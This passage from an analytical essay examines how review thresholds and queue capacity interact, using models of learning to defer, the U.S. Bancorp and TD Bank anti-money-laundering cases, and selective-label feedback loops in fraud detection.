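| 0 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 12% | 0.35 | 33% |

The percentages follow from the example's distribution of risk scores, where the share of cases above a score *s* is (1 − *s*)⁵(1 + 5*s*). A case scored 0.40 has an expected loss of 8 in normal operation. The same case goes to a person when the queue cost is zero and gets cleared when the queue cost is 10.

The threshold rises with the backlog because a longer queue takes longer to empty, and an extra case makes the queue one case longer until it empties. In the example, each waiting case costs 0.5 a minute, so an extra case costs roughly 10 if the queue will be empty in 20 minutes and roughly 20 if it will take 40.

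The case for lowering the threshold during drift is less certain. Errors cause larger losses, which favours review. But if the drift lasts, many more cases will soon need a person, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and raises the queue cost. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls only under the added assumption that the smallest increase in expected loss at any score is at least as large as the largest increase in queue cost at any backlog.

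The paper's own example barely fits this assumption. A case with a score of 0 has no expected loss in either state, so the smallest increase is zero, and drift would have to leave the queue cost no higher than before. The proof still holds under a much weaker assumption, that the expected loss at the old threshold rises by at least as much as the queue cost. At the example's old threshold of 0.49, the loss doubles from 12 to 24, so the threshold falls unless drift raises the queue cost from 10 to above 22.

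An operator with too few reviewers can't make up for the shortage by changing the threshold. If the operator limits the expected loss from cleared cases, that limit determines the highest safe threshold in each state, and people have to review every case above that threshold. Wang and Rachev average this required workload over normal and drift periods. If the average exceeds the rate at which the team can review cases, either the queue grows without end or the operator breaks the loss limit.

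In the example, ten cases arrive each minute and the system is in drift a fifth of the time. An operator who kept to thresholds of 0.20 and 0.14 would send reviewers about 6.8 cases a minute on average. Five reviewers who each finish 1.2 cases a minute can handle only 6, so the operator would have to hire more people, turn cases away or accept more risk. Wang and Rachev put the team's capacity at 7.5 cases a minute, which would make the policy workable but doesn't match these figures.

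### A simulation with a weak opponent

Wang and Rachev simulated 10,000 minutes of a content moderation queue under three policies:

| Policy | Severe errors | Average cases waiting or under review | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 40.85% | 0.22 | 58.37 |
| Threshold responds to the queue only | 4.65% | 5.78 | 27.00 |
| Threshold responds to queue and drift | 2.54% | 6.14 | 26.05 |

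The order is plausible, but the large gap below the first row is poor evidence against fixed thresholds. Wang and Rachev say the fixed threshold causes massive queues, but in their table its queue is almost empty. It averages 0.22 cases, including those under review, so the five reviewers received less than 3% of all cases and were idle nearly all the time. The threshold must have been about 0.64 or higher.

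A fixed threshold of 0.30 would have sent the team 4.2 cases a minute, well within its capacity. Under the stated settings, errors, fees and delays would then have cost about 23 a minute. If the table gives costs per minute, that is less than half the reported cost of the fixed policy and lower than that of the supposedly optimal policy, so either the table or the stated settings must be wrong. Wang and Rachev also don't define a severe error.

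The comparison between the two adaptive policies is fairer. Responding to drift as well as the queue cut severe errors by almost half, though it lowered the total cost by under 4%. This benefit depends on the operator knowing at once that drift has begun. Wang and Rachev suggest statistical tests on the inputs, but these will miss a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

Drift in the simulation also lasts only five minutes on average, while Wang and Rachev say that replacing a faulty model takes hours to weeks. A team can handle five minutes of drift by letting the review queue grow, but it can't do that for weeks. The simulated reviewers also never make mistakes, though Wang and Rachev acknowledge that a backlog may tire real ones. If it does, sending them more cases during drift would make each review worse.

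### Other rules for busy reviewers

Researchers study the general problem as "learning to defer," in which an algorithm learns which cases to hand to an expert. Most of this work assigns a fixed penalty to each use of the expert's time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) replace that penalty with a queue of posts waiting for review. The Facebook figures they cite for spring 2023 work out to four million posts a month for each reviewer.

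Lykouris and Weng object to the usual design, in which posts that score between two fixed thresholds go to human review. The queue overflows when many borderline posts arrive at once, and when few arrive, reviewers sit idle although they have time to check posts just outside that range, where the system still makes mistakes.

They also argue that the decision to review a post should depend on the loss a review could avoid, rather than on the post's expected harm. If every post of one type is slightly harmful, the system can remove them all, and a reviewer would add nothing. If nine in ten posts of another type are harmless and the tenth does serious damage, a reviewer who can tell them apart is very useful, even if the average harm isn't near either threshold. Their rule estimates the avoidable loss and admits a post to review if this loss, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar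 posts already waiting.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. In its main tests, a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs 0.25, so the simple cost rule would again put the threshold at 75% if experts replied instantly. But the experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds, and each waiting case costs 0.03 a round. Under the paper's formula, the system should then never defer an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, and this threshold falls further as the queue fills. Once eight cases are waiting, the queue is full and the system has to use the model's answer, however doubtful.

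Methods that took the queue into account generally did much better than those that ignored it, provided the experts were slow enough for a queue to form. The quality of the confidence score also mattered. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and checking how well they agreed. On medical exam questions, agreement between the answers was only a weak sign that they were correct. Even when all 20 agreed, the larger of two small models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

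On those questions, a rule that treated agreement as the true probability of being right wasted 20 to 65 times as much as the best method that learned from the experts' verdicts. On two sets of maths problems, where agreement was a better guide, the rule often did about as well as the methods that learned. These experts were also always right.

All these rules weigh the size of the review queue against an estimate of the harm the cleared cases will cause. Without that estimate, the amount of review depends only on how many cases the staff can handle.

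### How U.S. Bancorp fitted its alerts to its staff

Two American banks did something close to that. US banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Software raises an alert, an investigator looks into it, and the bank files a report if the activity seems suspicious. Both banks' software relied mainly on written rules rather than modern AI, but it sent cases to human reviewers in the same way.

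U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts it took from its monitoring software, according to facts its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted in a 2018 agreement with the Justice Department. When the bank began using the software in 2004, the vendor recommended that the system produce a fixed number of alerts each month. One component scored every transaction by how unusual it was for the customer, and the bank reviewed up to 1,500 of the resulting alerts a month. By 2009 it had cut that limit to 500, although the bank had grown. It also ran 22 written rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most.

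A cap on the number of reviews sets a threshold that can move without anyone changing a setting. If a bank reviews the top 500 of 50,000 transactions, it reviews the top 1%. If the number of transactions doubles, it reviews the top 0.5%, so a transaction needs a higher score to reach an investigator. A wave of money laundering has the same effect, because more transactions score highly and the bank still reviews only 500. In Wang and Rachev's model, the threshold rises with the backlog but can come down when errors grow more costly, whereas a fixed cap doesn't adjust for the cost of errors.

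For some rules on wire transfers, the bank let the software raise every alert and then chose which to investigate. In June 2013 the software flagged over 57,000 customers, perhaps with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank knew from its own tests what it was missing. From at least 2007 it did below-threshold testing, in which investigators reviewed a sample of alerts that fell just short of the cut-off for review. In a December 2009 memo, the head of anti-money-laundering work wrote that 17 of 47 such alerts had led to a report. He gave this as 26%, but it is 36%. The sample was small, but later tests gave similar results. In November 2011 an employee put the rate over the past year at 30% to 80% for the four rules that the bank tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50%, so every two extra reviews would have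 produced about one extra report.

Staff who set the alert thresholds at U.S. Bancorp wanted to lower them but had nobody to investigate the additional alerts. In April 2012 the bank instead stopped testing for customers below them whose activity should be reported. An employee wrote in the minutes that most of the customers found by this testing would eventually cross the threshold. The colleague who came up with this explanation admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it. U.S. Bancorp has since accepted that it stopped the testing mainly because of the high rate of reportable activity, which it lacked the staff to pursue.

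A new officer ordered an end to the cap on the scored alerts soon after he arrived in 2012. In February 2013, the bank replaced the cap with a fixed score threshold, set to produce about 500 alerts a month. The threshold would have appeared to reflect risk to an outsider who looked only at the settings.

Another rule blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

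After regulators intervened, the bank re-examined six months of transactions without the limits. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, covering about $719 million. Some of these came from money transfers by non-customers, which the bank hadn't monitored. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports to the suppressed alerts alone.

The look-back produced about one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower yield than the 25% to 80% that prosecutors cite for the below-threshold tests in the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. These figures are compatible because the tests sampled alerts just under the cut-off for a few rules, while the look-back went much further down and covered other kinds of transactions. If the rules have any value, the yield should fall with distance from the cut-off. The tests therefore show that the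 bank should have lowered its thresholds, but not by how much.

U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, which also covered its failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and later had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

### How TD Bank kept its costs flat

TD Bank limited its monitoring in a different way, by leaving most transactions out of the system altogether. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty, the system covered only about 8% of transactions by number. It excluded most cheques and nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks. Between January 2018 and April 2024, transactions worth 18.3 trillion dollars went unmonitored. Many of them were low-risk, so this total doesn't show how much crime the bank missed.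 According to FinCEN, the bank failed to report about 1.5 billion dollars in suspicious transactions.

Senior executives at the bank expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. Under this policy, staff could remove alerts much more easily than add them. The bank retired at least nine monitoring rules and, by the Justice Department's account, added none between 2014 and late 2022. When staff proposed changes to the rules for high-risk countries, managers approved only those that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives".

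Other thresholds became useless as the bank's business changed. In 2017 the bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing rules for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in any 30 days, so customers could hardly ever set off these alerts. Employees pointed this out, and in late 2021 managers put a dedicated Zelle rule on hold.

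TD Bank's executives also knew that another bank, which must have been U.S. Bancorp, had reached a settlement in February 2018 over abandoned threshold tests. One of them assured an oversight committee that TD tested below every threshold, but the bank had effectively stopped such testing by the start of 2018. Over the next five years, it tested one of about 40 rules.

### When the target is speed or automation

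Like a budget, an automation target can change the threshold. The system described earlier escalates 2,000 of its 100,000 daily cases and catches 800 of the 1,000 exceptions. If management wants it to settle 99% of cases automatically instead of 98%, the operator can raise the score needed for review so that only the top 1,000 cases reach a person. This meets the target and shortens the queue. If 600 of those cases are exceptions, precision rises from 40% to 60%, but missed exceptions double from 200 to 400, and the dashboard doesn't show this increase.

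A target for waiting time works in much the same way. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of cases waiting divided by the number that reviewers finish per hour. With 300 cases waiting and 100 finished per hour, the average wait is three hours. The operator can shorten it by hiring reviewers, having them spend less time on each case, or sending them fewer cases. Changing the threshold to send fewer cases takes a minute, while hiring takes months and costs money, and any losses from the change will appear later in someone else's figures. A platform that cuts its moderation staff but keeps its target for response times creates the same pressure to change the threshold.

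FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes this pressure at TD Bank. The bank neither admits nor denies the parts of the order that go beyond its guilty plea. In 2018 it had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts, and staff handled fewer than 60% of alerts on time. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the head of anti-money-laundering work replied in part that he would look for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". He and the officer responsible for US compliance had listed working within a flat budget as an accomplishment in their performance reviews.

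The bank added staff and overtime, and the backlog cleared in 2020. But as investigators worked through more alerts, they also asked the bank to close more accounts, which shifted the pressure to account closures. Until mid-2019, one person handled all such requests for retail customers. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion.

### The case for rationing

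Some limits on alerts are reasonable, because most alerts are false and investigating them leaves less time for real ones. Even in U.S. Bancorp's look-back, which regulators required because the bank had reviewed too little, about ten alerts in 11 led to no report. If the team can't grow and the scores rank cases well, reviewing the 500 highest-scoring alerts will find more real cases than reviewing 500 at random. Wang and Rachev's model supports limiting alerts this way, since its threshold rises when reviewers are busy.

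Criteria can also drift towards too much review. Regulators had once suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. According to guidance that the Federal Reserve and four other regulators issued in October 2025, people came to read this as a duty to review the customer again after every report, and the regulators made clear that banks have no such duty. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) notes that many in the industry complain about the burden of suspicious activity reports and question their value.

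The rules for US bank examiners leave some room for rationing too. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the council of federal bank regulators (FFIEC), tells examiners that alert volumes "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" means that a bank may consider its capacity but must also consider risk.

The argument for rationing depends on the size of the team being fixed. That is true for a shift manager, who can't hire anyone by this afternoon, but a bank with over $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators chose the size of its team. Wang and Rachev make a similar distinction when they advise operators to stop adjusting thresholds once the compulsory workload exceeds the team's capacity.

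An operator can use below-threshold testing to judge whether its review team is big enough. If one in a hundred of the alerts just under the cut-off is worth reporting, the team may well be big enough, but if it's one in two, the team is almost certainly too small. U.S. Bancorp could have made a respectable case for its caps by showing regulators the test results and explaining what it would cost to lower the threshold, but it lost that option when it stopped testing.

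### Did people stop seeing the problem?

Staff at both banks knew about the gaps for years. A popular explanation for this tolerance is the "normalization of deviance", an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in *The Challenger Launch Decision* to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a group departs from its standard and no disaster follows, so the departure becomes normal and the next one is easier.

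In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, Vaughan concluded that NASA's engineers and managers had together arrived at a view of the situation that let them carry on despite repeated evidence of a fault. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA had first looked to her like a typical case of misconduct by calculating managers. The actions that had looked like violations were consistent with NASA's own rules.

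Vaughan had started from the rival account, in which managers are "amoral calculators" who break the law when they expect the gains to exceed the penalties. She describes this common picture in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. The two accounts imply different behaviour, because people who know a practice is wrong have a reason to hide it that people who have come to see it as normal lack.

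By this test, normalization explains the start of U.S. Bancorp's practice better than its end. The fixed number of alerts began as a vendor's recommendation. The memos typically justified each cut with a sensible reason, freeing investigators for the written rules that found more. But as early as 2005, bank documents described limits based on staffing as a risk. Later an employee left the real reason for ending the tests out of the minutes, partly because he knew the regulator would disapprove. The chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, noting that subordinates and regulators had warned him.

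The officer who wrote the 2009 memo fits Vaughan's account least well, because he adapted to the budget without ever coming to believe that the practice was all right. He warned that his staff was "dangerously thin" and asked twice for a meeting about hiring more people. Several months after the second request, the bank hired two investigators. In July 2010, when his staff proposed a system that would have added 340 alerts a month, he refused to adopt it until there were people to work on them. By 2013 he was describing the programme to a colleague as "smoke and mirrors" for the regulator's benefit.

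TD Bank is a more mixed case. In about 2011 it switched off several rules on large cash transactions, intending to test and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. For more than a decade it did no systematic review of its decision to exclude whole types of transactions from monitoring. That looks like a temporary exception that became normal, but employees knew about the gaps. They repeatedly proposed ways to close them, and in 2021 a manager joked that criminals would consider the bank an "easy target".

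Two criminal cases can't show how common each pattern is, because prosecutors are more likely to pursue organisations that hid something. An operator that has honestly stopped noticing its missed exceptions may never come to anyone's attention. The remedies also differ. Fresh evidence may be enough to change people's minds when they have stopped seeing a problem. It wasn't enough at U.S. Bancorp, which had such evidence for about five years. The people who received it would have had to find the money to act on it.

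## When the system learns only from the cases it escalated: evidence from fraud queues

U.S. Bancorp knew what its thresholds missed because, for some years, investigators checked a sample of alerts below them. Many fraud teams have no such sample and retrain their models on investigators' verdicts on escalated cases. Each retraining can then widen a gap in the escalation criterion.

Verdicts of this kind are selective labels, true outcomes known only for cases treated in a certain way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such labels estimates something narrower than its operator wants. The operator wants *P*(*Y*|*X*), the probability of fraud given the data the system has on a payment, but the model estimates *P*(*Y*|*X*, checked), the probability of fraud among payments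 of that kind that somebody chose to check. If nobody ever checks a certain kind of payment, the model's score for it is a guess based on other kinds.

### The loop, and a fraud it never finds

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe the loop as it runs at the payments company Worldline, slightly simplified:

1. The model scores the day's authorised payments and ranks them.
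2. Investigators phone the holders of the top-ranked cards, about 100 a day.
3. Their verdicts, "fraudulent" or "genuine", become training labels.
4. The company retrains the model, which ranks the next day's payments.

The other payments get their labels later. Some cardholders dispute charges, and after a set time the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

Suppose investigators can check 100 payments a day. Each day, 100 payments fit a known fraud pattern, and 60 of them are fraudulent. Another 100 go to a type of small online shop where fraud has been rare. The training data include 1,000 payments to such shops, 20 of them fraudulent, so the model gives these payments a score of 2%. Then fraudsters start using these shops, and 80 of the 100 daily payments to them are fraudulent.

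Investigators use all their checks on the known pattern because it scores 60%. If the company immediately counts the unchecked payments as clean, it adds 100 apparently clean shop payments to the training data each day.

| | Start | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the known pattern | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Score of the new pattern | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| True fraud rate of the new pattern | 80% | 80% | 80% |
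| Frauds found per day | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Frauds missed per day | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Precision stays at 60% throughout, so the queue seems to be working well. Investigators would find more fraud if they stopped checking the known pattern and checked the shops instead, but they see no evidence of this. Leaving unchecked payments out of the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because the score then stays at 2%, which is still much too low for anyone to check these payments.

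A model can also miss new fraud because the old kind was so easy to spot. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, added two artificial features to real applications for bank accounts. The features helped identify fraud during the training period but were useless afterwards, as if fraudsters had adapted. The models relied mostly on these two features and failed to learn some useful patterns in the rest of the data. They ended up doing worse than models trained without the two features.

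### Review and blocking hide opposite errors

In the example, an alert leads to a review, so the operator learns which alerts were false alarms, while missed frauds go unlabelled. If an alert blocks the payment instead, the operator can't identify the false alarms. It often becomes clear whether a payment was fraudulent after it goes through, but nobody can find out what a blocked payment would have been.

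Tax, de Vries and colleagues, who worked on fraud at the travel site Booking.com, warn in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that the company shouldn't treat a blocked payment as a label, because the block reflects only a suspicion. They also note that when the company approves a payment, it can see what happened and infer whether blocking it would have been right, but it can learn neither after a block.

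Stripe's default settings can produce both problems, since Radar blocks the highest scores and allows the lowest.

Pombal and colleagues measured what happens when a bank ignores this warning and records every blocked application as fraud, which they say is common practice. They used more than 500,000 real account applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. In each of four monthly rounds, they trained a model, let it make decisions and added those decisions to the training data. Each time, they set the blocking threshold so that the model would appear to block 5% of honest applicants.

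Pombal and colleagues found that by the last round the model was blocking 30% of honest applicants in the older age group, up from 8% in the first. If 10,000 honest older people applied, the bank would turn away 3,000 of them but believe it had turned away 500.

The error grows because each false alarm enters the next training set as an example of fraud, so the next model flags more people like the applicant who was wrongly flagged. The bank doesn't notice because it also uses these labels to test the model. When the new model blocks an honest person whom the old model would also have blocked, the test counts this as correct. Setting a separate threshold for each age group didn't fix the problem, since the bank has to set those thresholds using the same faulty labels. Dropping the oldest training data seemed to narrow the gap between the bank's estimate of its false alarm rate and the true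 rate, but it increased the difference between age groups.

This was a simulation on real data, in which the researchers knew outcomes that a bank would not have seen. It also assumes that no blocked applicant gets the decision overturned. Appeals would supply some of the missing labels, but only for applicants who appeal.

### Late labels, and crimes without a complainant

Missed cases are easier to find in card fraud than in many other uses of escalation, because victims read their bank statements. According to Tax and colleagues, an investigation takes between minutes and days, while outside reports of fraud take days or weeks to arrive. These later reports provide labels for payments that no investigator looked at.

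In the example, suppose cardholders report 90% of the shop frauds, always after 30 days. That gives 72 fraud labels for every 100 shop payments. Much now depends on what the company does with payments that are too recent for complaints:

- If it keeps counting them as clean and trains on everything, the new pattern's score is only 11% on day 37, when it has a week of complaints.
- If it trains a model on the latest week of payments that are at least 30 days old, that model gives the new pattern a score of 72%, well above the known pattern's 60%.

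With the second method, investigators would start to see the new fraud after about five weeks. By then about 3,000 fraudulent payments would have gone through, so late labels limit the damage but don't prevent it. If fraudsters change their pattern every month, the labels will always describe the previous pattern.

Money laundering is much harder to correct this way. A person whose card has been stolen has good reason to call the bank, but a customer who launders money through their own account will not report it. A bank that counts unchecked transactions as clean after 30 days without a report would learn very little from the lack of reports. At U.S. Bancorp, the evidence about missed cases came from people who looked for them. Even checking an alert gives the bank a weaker label than calling a cardholder does, because a suspicious activity report records a suspicion, not a confirmed crime.

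Most work done by AI systems probably falls between the two. For example, customers may complain when a customer-service system wrongly refuses them a refund, but they have no reason to complain when it wrongly grants one.

### Separate models for early and late labels

Fraud models can learn from investigators' verdicts, which are recent but cover only suspicious payments, and from labels that arrive later, which cover all payments but are out of date. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, tested whether it is better to train one model on both kinds of label or to train a separate model on each and average their scores.

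Researchers replayed 21.8 million card payments from late 2013 and 7.6 million from 2014, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Each day the simulated investigators checked the 100 riskiest payments, and the labels for all other payments arrived after a week. With a single model, an average of 56 of the 100 alerts were frauds in both periods. With two models, the average was 70 in 2013 and 66 in 2014. The investigators' few verdicts hardly affect a single model because it also learns from millions of late labels.

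The two models also handled sudden change better. In one test, the researchers joined payments from October 2013 directly to payments from September 2014. The single model's precision fell from 76% in the month before the join to 39% in the month after, while the two models' precision fell from 79% to 59%. This was the largest drop in three such tests. In another test, the precision of both systems rose, so a sudden change doesn't always make fraud harder to find.

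The 2017 study extended the data to more than 75 million payments and counted cards instead of payments, since investigators who call a cardholder look at everything recent on the card. The results for 2014 and 2015 show what a model gains and loses by learning only from escalated cases:

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts only | 32 | 0.87 |
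| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two models | 37 | 0.94 |
| Every true label from the past week | 30 | 0.96 |

No company can reach the ideal in the last row, because investigators would have to check every payment. A model trained only on verdicts still found slightly more fraudulent cards than this ideal. Because the number of checks is fixed at 100, finding more frauds per 100 checks also means catching a larger share of all frauds. The loop is useful for choosing the next 100 cards, which is what it was built to do.

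But the last column shows that the model trained on verdicts was by far the worst at ranking payments in general. If the company hired more investigators and went further down the list, or used the scores to decide which payments are safe, it would be relying on the part of the ranking the model had learned least about.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, alerts in the two-model system have average scores close to 1, so both models must give a payment a very high score before anyone checks it. If only the model trained on late labels detects a new fraud, the other model's low score may keep it out of the queue. Second, the researchers scored each system against labels that also depended on investigators or cardholders noticing fraud. A fraud that neither noticed counts as a genuine payment in the data, so a system that missed it would not be penalised.

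### The price of checking less suspicious cases

An obvious way out of the loop is to check some payments that don't look suspicious. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tried this on 12 million Worldline payments over 60 days in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*. In active learning, the system chooses which cases a person should label. The researchers compared about 18 ways to choose, again with 100 checks a day.

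The standard method checks the 100 riskiest payments. The alternatives used five of the 100 checks on other payments, such as random ones or ones with scores near 50%, where the model was least sure. None of them beat the standard method on its own, and random checks made precision significantly worse.

Such checks take a lot of work for each fraudulent card they find. Of the cards that scored above 0.99, 62% were fraudulent, compared with 0.35%, or about one in 290, of those that scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The rate across all cards was 0.13%.

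The experiment fairly measures the short-term loss from random checks but provides little evidence of their long-term benefit. Five random checks a day come to 300 over the 60 days. With one payment in 500 fraudulent, they would find less than one fraud on average, which can't teach a model anything about a new pattern. A company would need many more checks, or a better way to choose them, to expect to learn something.

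The researchers got better results with less effort by taking 1,000 random payments a day that nobody had checked and labelling them all genuine, which is wrong for only about two in 1,000. This raised precision by 5.8%. Investigators' verdicts come almost entirely from suspicious payments, so a model trained on them gets few examples of ordinary payments, which the extra labels supply.

The same assumption also hid the new fraud in the worked example, but there it added far more labels. Carcillo and colleagues found that precision was highest when they added labels to 2% of the day's payments and fell when they added many more. With 1,000 labels added among 200,000 daily payments, a pattern with 100 payments a day would get one false "genuine" label every two or three days, whereas the company in the example gave it 80 a day.

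Another option is to ignore labels and look for payments unlike the rest, which would avoid the loop. Carcillo and colleagues tested six methods of this kind, and all were far less accurate. Most unusual payments are innocent, and good fraudsters try to look normal.

### Why reweighting the labels fails

The standard statistical correction for an unrepresentative sample is to weight each case by one divided by its chance of being in the sample. If investigators check one in 20 payments of some kind, each checked payment counts as 20, and the weighted sample resembles the full set of payments.

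Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied a version of this correction to the model trained on verdicts, and it found fewer fraudulent cards, 26 per 100 checked instead of 32. Investigators are more likely to check payments that look riskier, so the correction gives the least weight to the payments that most resemble fraud. The same correction worked when the researchers picked the labelled payments at random from those above 500 euros. The choice then depended only on the amount, which was an input to the model, and not on suspicion of fraud.

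De-Arteaga and colleagues identify a more basic problem with this remedy, which works only if every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. If investigators never check payments to small online shops, there are no labeled shop payments to give more weight.

They suggest using experts' decisions as labels instead, for the kinds of cases where experts almost always decide the same way. They tested this on records of 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only if staff investigated the report. Adding "no placement" labels to reports that staff would almost certainly have dismissed made little difference to accuracy, partly because there were few such reports. In a version of the test with partly artificial outcomes, a model trained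 only on investigated reports did badly on the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated reports alone didn't reveal this.

The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may instead agree because they share a misconception. Relying on agreement would be dangerous in a fraud queue, because investigators who have never seen a new type of fraud will agree that it looks fine.

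### Groups that drop out for good

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, study what they call censoring, the extreme case in which a system never gets labels for a certain kind of case, however often it retrains. Their main example is a lender that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A review queue has the same structure, since only cases above the threshold get labels.

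A group can fall below the threshold if, for example, the original training data contains none of its good cases or its features change between training and use.

Errors in the records are enough too. In one example from the paper, 70 of 100 applicants in a group would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those 70 as bad payers, so only 42 appear to be good. A lender that requires a repayment probability above 50% then rejects the whole group and collects no more labels that could correct the records.

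A temporary change of threshold can also have lasting effects. In one simulation, a single adjustment to the approval criterion in the first round excluded a group that made up 15% of applicants, and every later model continued to reject that group. Similarly, if a review queue takes fewer cases during one busy month and the system retrains on that month's verdicts, restoring the old threshold may not bring the lost cases back, because their scores have changed.

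To see whether retraining alone would fix the problem, the researchers ran systems for 12 rounds on several kinds of artificial population. In one population, the system approved 0.3% of the affected group, while a system that started with representative data approved 60%. Yet the first system scored better on the cases with labels, with an AUC of 0.799 against 0.782. On the whole population, its AUC was lower, at 0.679 against 0.776. The labeled cases included very few from the affected group, so errors about that group had little effect on the first comparison.

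Twelve rounds are too few to prove that a system would never recover, and in another population the system approved 2.7% of the group. But Chien and colleagues give a good reason to distrust performance figures that come only from escalated cases.

### When retraining settles on a wrong answer

Fraudsters react to the model, so it also changes the payments themselves, which we have so far treated as fixed. Researchers call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. Performative prediction is the study of what happens when an operator repeatedly retrains a model on data that the model has helped to shape.

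Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, start from a theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. It concerns stable models, which are models that fit best the data that appear once they are in use. An operator who retrains a stable model gets the same model back. Retraining leads to a stable model if

*εβ*/*γ* < 1

Here *ε* measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, *β* how strongly a change in the data shifts the training signal, and *γ* how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. If the ratio is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. Roughly, retraining converges on that model as long as people don't react too strongly.

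The theorem assumes that the operator sees every label. Valdrighi and colleagues use a small example to show that selective labels can make the result fail even when nobody reacts to the model. Translated to a review queue, the example has two types of case, coded *x* = 1 and *x* = −1. Nine in ten cases are of the second type, and every case is an exception. The model has one adjustable number, *θ*, which can't be negative, and it scores each case *θx*. Cases that score zero or more go to review, and only they get labels.

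With all the labels, the best *θ* is zero, which makes the model treat the two types alike and send everything to review. But if *θ* starts slightly above zero, only the first type goes to review, and all of those cases are exceptions. Retraining on them makes *θ* as large as possible, because that maximizes the model's confidence about the reviewed cases. It also gives the second type, which makes up 90% of cases, the lowest possible score, so the system classes all of them as certainly safe when none are. Further reviews don't correct this, because their results always match the model's predictions.

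The example is artificial, and a slightly richer model could have learned that everything is an exception. It does show which conditions are enough for retraining to settle on a wrong answer:

- Only cases above a fixed threshold get labels, with no random checks and no late outcomes.
- The first model puts the affected cases below that threshold.
- The model judges those cases by extending what it has learned from the labelled ones, and the extension is wrong.

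If the unlabelled cases match the model's predictions, the same loop reaches a good answer. The operator can't tell from the labels alone whether this has happened.

Valdrighi and colleagues also offer a partial solution, which assumes that similar cases have similar outcomes. Specifically, the rate of positives can change by at most *L* per unit of distance between cases. The operator can then use the nearest labelled cases to work out the highest and lowest plausible rates for each unlabelled case, and train the model against the worst possibility in that range. Under the theorem's condition, this keeps the model within a fixed distance of the stable model that full labels would have produced. That guaranteed distance is smaller when *L* is small and when the labelled cases lie close to the unlabelled ones.

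In their simulated lending market, the method came closer to the full-label result than competing methods did. Its weak point is *L*, which the operator can't learn from labelled cases alone. New fraud also fits the assumption poorly, because when criminals take over a type of shop, two payments that look nearly identical can suddenly carry very different risks.

### When the loop corrects itself

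A fraud queue can recover from this kind of error if it receives labels for cases the model didn't choose. For card fraud, complaints are the most dependable source of these labels, but they arrive late. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues delayed the late labels by 15 days, a model retrained daily on those labels alone found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in both sets of data. A model that was never updated found 23 in the larger set and 20 in the smaller. The two-model system, which also learned from fresh verdicts, found 38 in both. Late labels seem to help most when they bring a new kind of case into the queue, where investigators can then supply recent labels for it.

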